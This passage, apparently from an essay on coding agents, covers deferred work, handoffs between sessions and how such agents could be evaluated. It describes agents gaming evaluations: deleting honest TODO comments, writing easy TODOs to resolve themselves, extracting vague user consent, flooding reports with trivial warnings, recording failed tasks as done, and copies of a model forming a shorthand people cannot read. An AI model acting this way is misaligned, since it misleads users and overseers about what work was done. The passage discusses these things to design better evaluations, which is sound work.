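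In all these methods, the reward still ends with the task, so the agent learns to write for its own next context window, not for someone who opens the file next month.

### Scoring a session by its successors

*Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rewarding notes for their use in later sessions, although its tasks involve answering questions, not writing code. A model reads a long text in pieces and keeps a memory without knowing what questions will follow. Several separate sessions then use that memory, each to answer a different question. The session that built the memory is rewarded for the share of questions answered correctly, plus a smaller amount for using its tools correctly.

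The model makes 16 attempts at building a memory for each text, and training favours the attempts that help later sessions most. Across 13 benchmarks, the system averaged 75.9 points with this training and 59.7 without it.

The same idea could apply to code. What follows is a proposal, with no results behind it:

1. An agent works on a task and stops. The harness saves its files and notes but discards the conversation.
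2. Several new sessions start from those files. Each receives a task that the first agent didn't know about, such as showing a message when prices are unavailable.
3. Hidden tests score the first agent's work and each successor's.
4. The first agent's reward combines its own score with the successors' average.

Suppose two versions of `fetch_prices` both pass their own tests. One has a full note about the server, and three of four successor agents succeed. The other says "TODO: handle timeouts", and one of four succeeds. If the reward gives equal weight to a version's own tests and its successors' success rate, the two versions receive 0.875 and 0.625. A reward based only on their own tests would be 1 for both.

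This would take a lot of compute, since four successors mean four extra runs for every attempt. The choice of successor also matters, because a very strong one might manage without the note and a very weak one might fail even with it. If the successors are always copies of the model in training, the model and its copies might develop a shorthand that people can't read, so some successors should be different models and a few should be people.

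### What an evaluation should record

Liu points out that benchmarks scoring only what one agent achieves can't detect what gets lost when another takes over. Some benchmarks now test the takeover directly. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,039 tasks that test whether the receiving agent can find the relevant evidence in a repository and continue from earlier conversations, tool use and file changes. With structured handoff information, all six receiving models got better at finding the evidence, and most got better at continuing the work.

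An evaluation of deferral should also count undisclosed gaps, meaning missing work that the agent didn't report. Suppose hidden tests and a review find five gaps in each of two agents' work:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Real gaps | 5 | 5 |
| TODO comments in the code | 3 | 0 |
| Gaps reported to the user | 3 | 0 |
| Undisclosed gaps | 2 | 5 |

Ranking by fewest TODO comments would put B first, and A could match B's score by deleting three honest comments. Counting undisclosed gaps instead puts A first and penalises A for deleting those comments. But evaluators can count only the gaps they find, so they need hidden tests or tasks with known gaps built in. An agent could also try to lower its count by listing every conceivable weakness, so evaluators should also count false and trivial warnings.

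The agent's own status field is a poor substitute for this check. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) examined 16 real cases of agents handing tasks to other agents in a harness built by their company, Corvic AI. Three of the tasks failed, and all three were recorded as done.

yunjeongiya suggests asking three more things: whether the code still behaves correctly a week later, how many of the TODOs that agents introduced somebody resolved, and whether the user agreed when an agent split the work. All three look beyond the moment when the change is merged, but an agent could game the last two. It could write easy TODOs and resolve them itself, or delete a comment without doing the work, as people do. A resolved TODO should therefore count only if a reviewer or a test confirms the repair. An agent could also get a user's agreement with a vague question, such as "Shall I keep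 this simple for now?", so the evaluation should record what the user was told.

The successor's effort is another useful measure. KC and Budathoki argue for counting it over the whole takeover, not just the first prompt. Effort is informative only when the successor also succeeds, because an agent that submits a broken program unchanged, as one did in SWE-Residual, needs very few steps.

Evaluators should also let agents build up their own history. *Experience Rot* (2026) studies agents whose experience from an earlier task has gone out of date. The agents succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves. When they were instead given a researcher-written history that included a step to check the result, they copied that step and succeeded 88% of the time. A benchmark with neat, researcher-written notes may therefore miss most of the problem.

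### If agents keep their memories

In 2026, several companies launched agents that persist between conversations, such as OpenAI's dots. If an agent remembers why it left out timeout handling, "TODO: handle timeouts" may be enough again.

Persistent memory would be enough to get an agent's TODOs resolved about as often as it is for people. Human authors have persistent memory, yet many of their TODO comments stay unresolved for years. An agent that remembers the context would still need a cue to return to the task and a reason to treat it as its own.

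The next reader may also be somebody else. In an example from a UT Austin course, Claude stores a project rule in its private memory on one laptop. An agent made by another company, or a session working from a fresh copy of the project, never sees that rule. The course therefore allows private memory for personal preferences, but its guidance is to keep facts about the project with the code.

Hunt and colleagues make a similar argument about agents that have their own computers. A shared disk gives several agents access to the same files, but it doesn't assign tasks or wake an agent that is waiting for a result. Their harness uses a shared board instead. An agent posts a task, asks for a notification and stops running. When something relevant happens, a separate agent called the Board Keeper adds the news to the task, which restarts the waiting agent.

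The sellers of this system ran a test which shows that a simpler tool can do part of its work. In a simulation, an agent that checked on a job every 15 minutes and kept its whole history used about 152,000 tokens over 24 hours. With the board, it used about 920 tokens however long the wait was, and a plain script that called the agent when the job ended reduced this to about 210. A script can therefore supply a cue using very few tokens if somebody can say exactly what to wait for. The board also handles conditions written in ordinary language, though the simulated Board Keeper missed 9 of 250 events that should have woken an agent.

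A good memory can also be out of date. In *Experience Rot*, experience that no longer applied lowered agents' success rate by 54 percentage points. An agent that remembers the old price server may be slower to notice that the new one is fast all night.

Liu's comparison of full histories with short notes showed that persistent memory is still worth having. An agent with a full record could often work out what its own TODO meant, but other readers would benefit only if they could see the record too.

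### Large changes and hidden flaws

A rule against deferral could also do harm. Suppose a user asks for a new colour in the price chart, and the agent notices that `fetch_prices` has no timeout. If the agent has to fix everything it finds, it may add the timeout, a test server, an error message and a new design for the empty chart. The user then has to review 200 lines instead of the one-line change they wanted. This is an argument about incentives, since no study of the size of changes under such rules has been found. However, yunjeongiya also notes that reviewers immediately spot changes they didn't ask for.

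A ban on TODO comments would be worse. An agent could obey it without fixing anything, and the project would lose the descriptions of known flaws that Alpert values. Some work also has to wait. One of Keleher's examples is a dependency that can't be updated until another project fixes a bug. The agents in ImpasseBench did harm by continuing when they should have stopped.

These objections apply to a ban on all deferral, but the finish-or-ask rule allows deferral if the user agrees. The rule is less clear about what counts as work the agent has started, and the user's request is a sensible boundary. If the user asked for `fetch_prices`, fixing a call that can hang forever is part of the job, so the agent should finish it or ask. If the request was only for a new colour, the agent should change it and mention the missing timeout in its report. It could also describe the flaw in a comment beside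 the call, if the user is happy to have that file changed.
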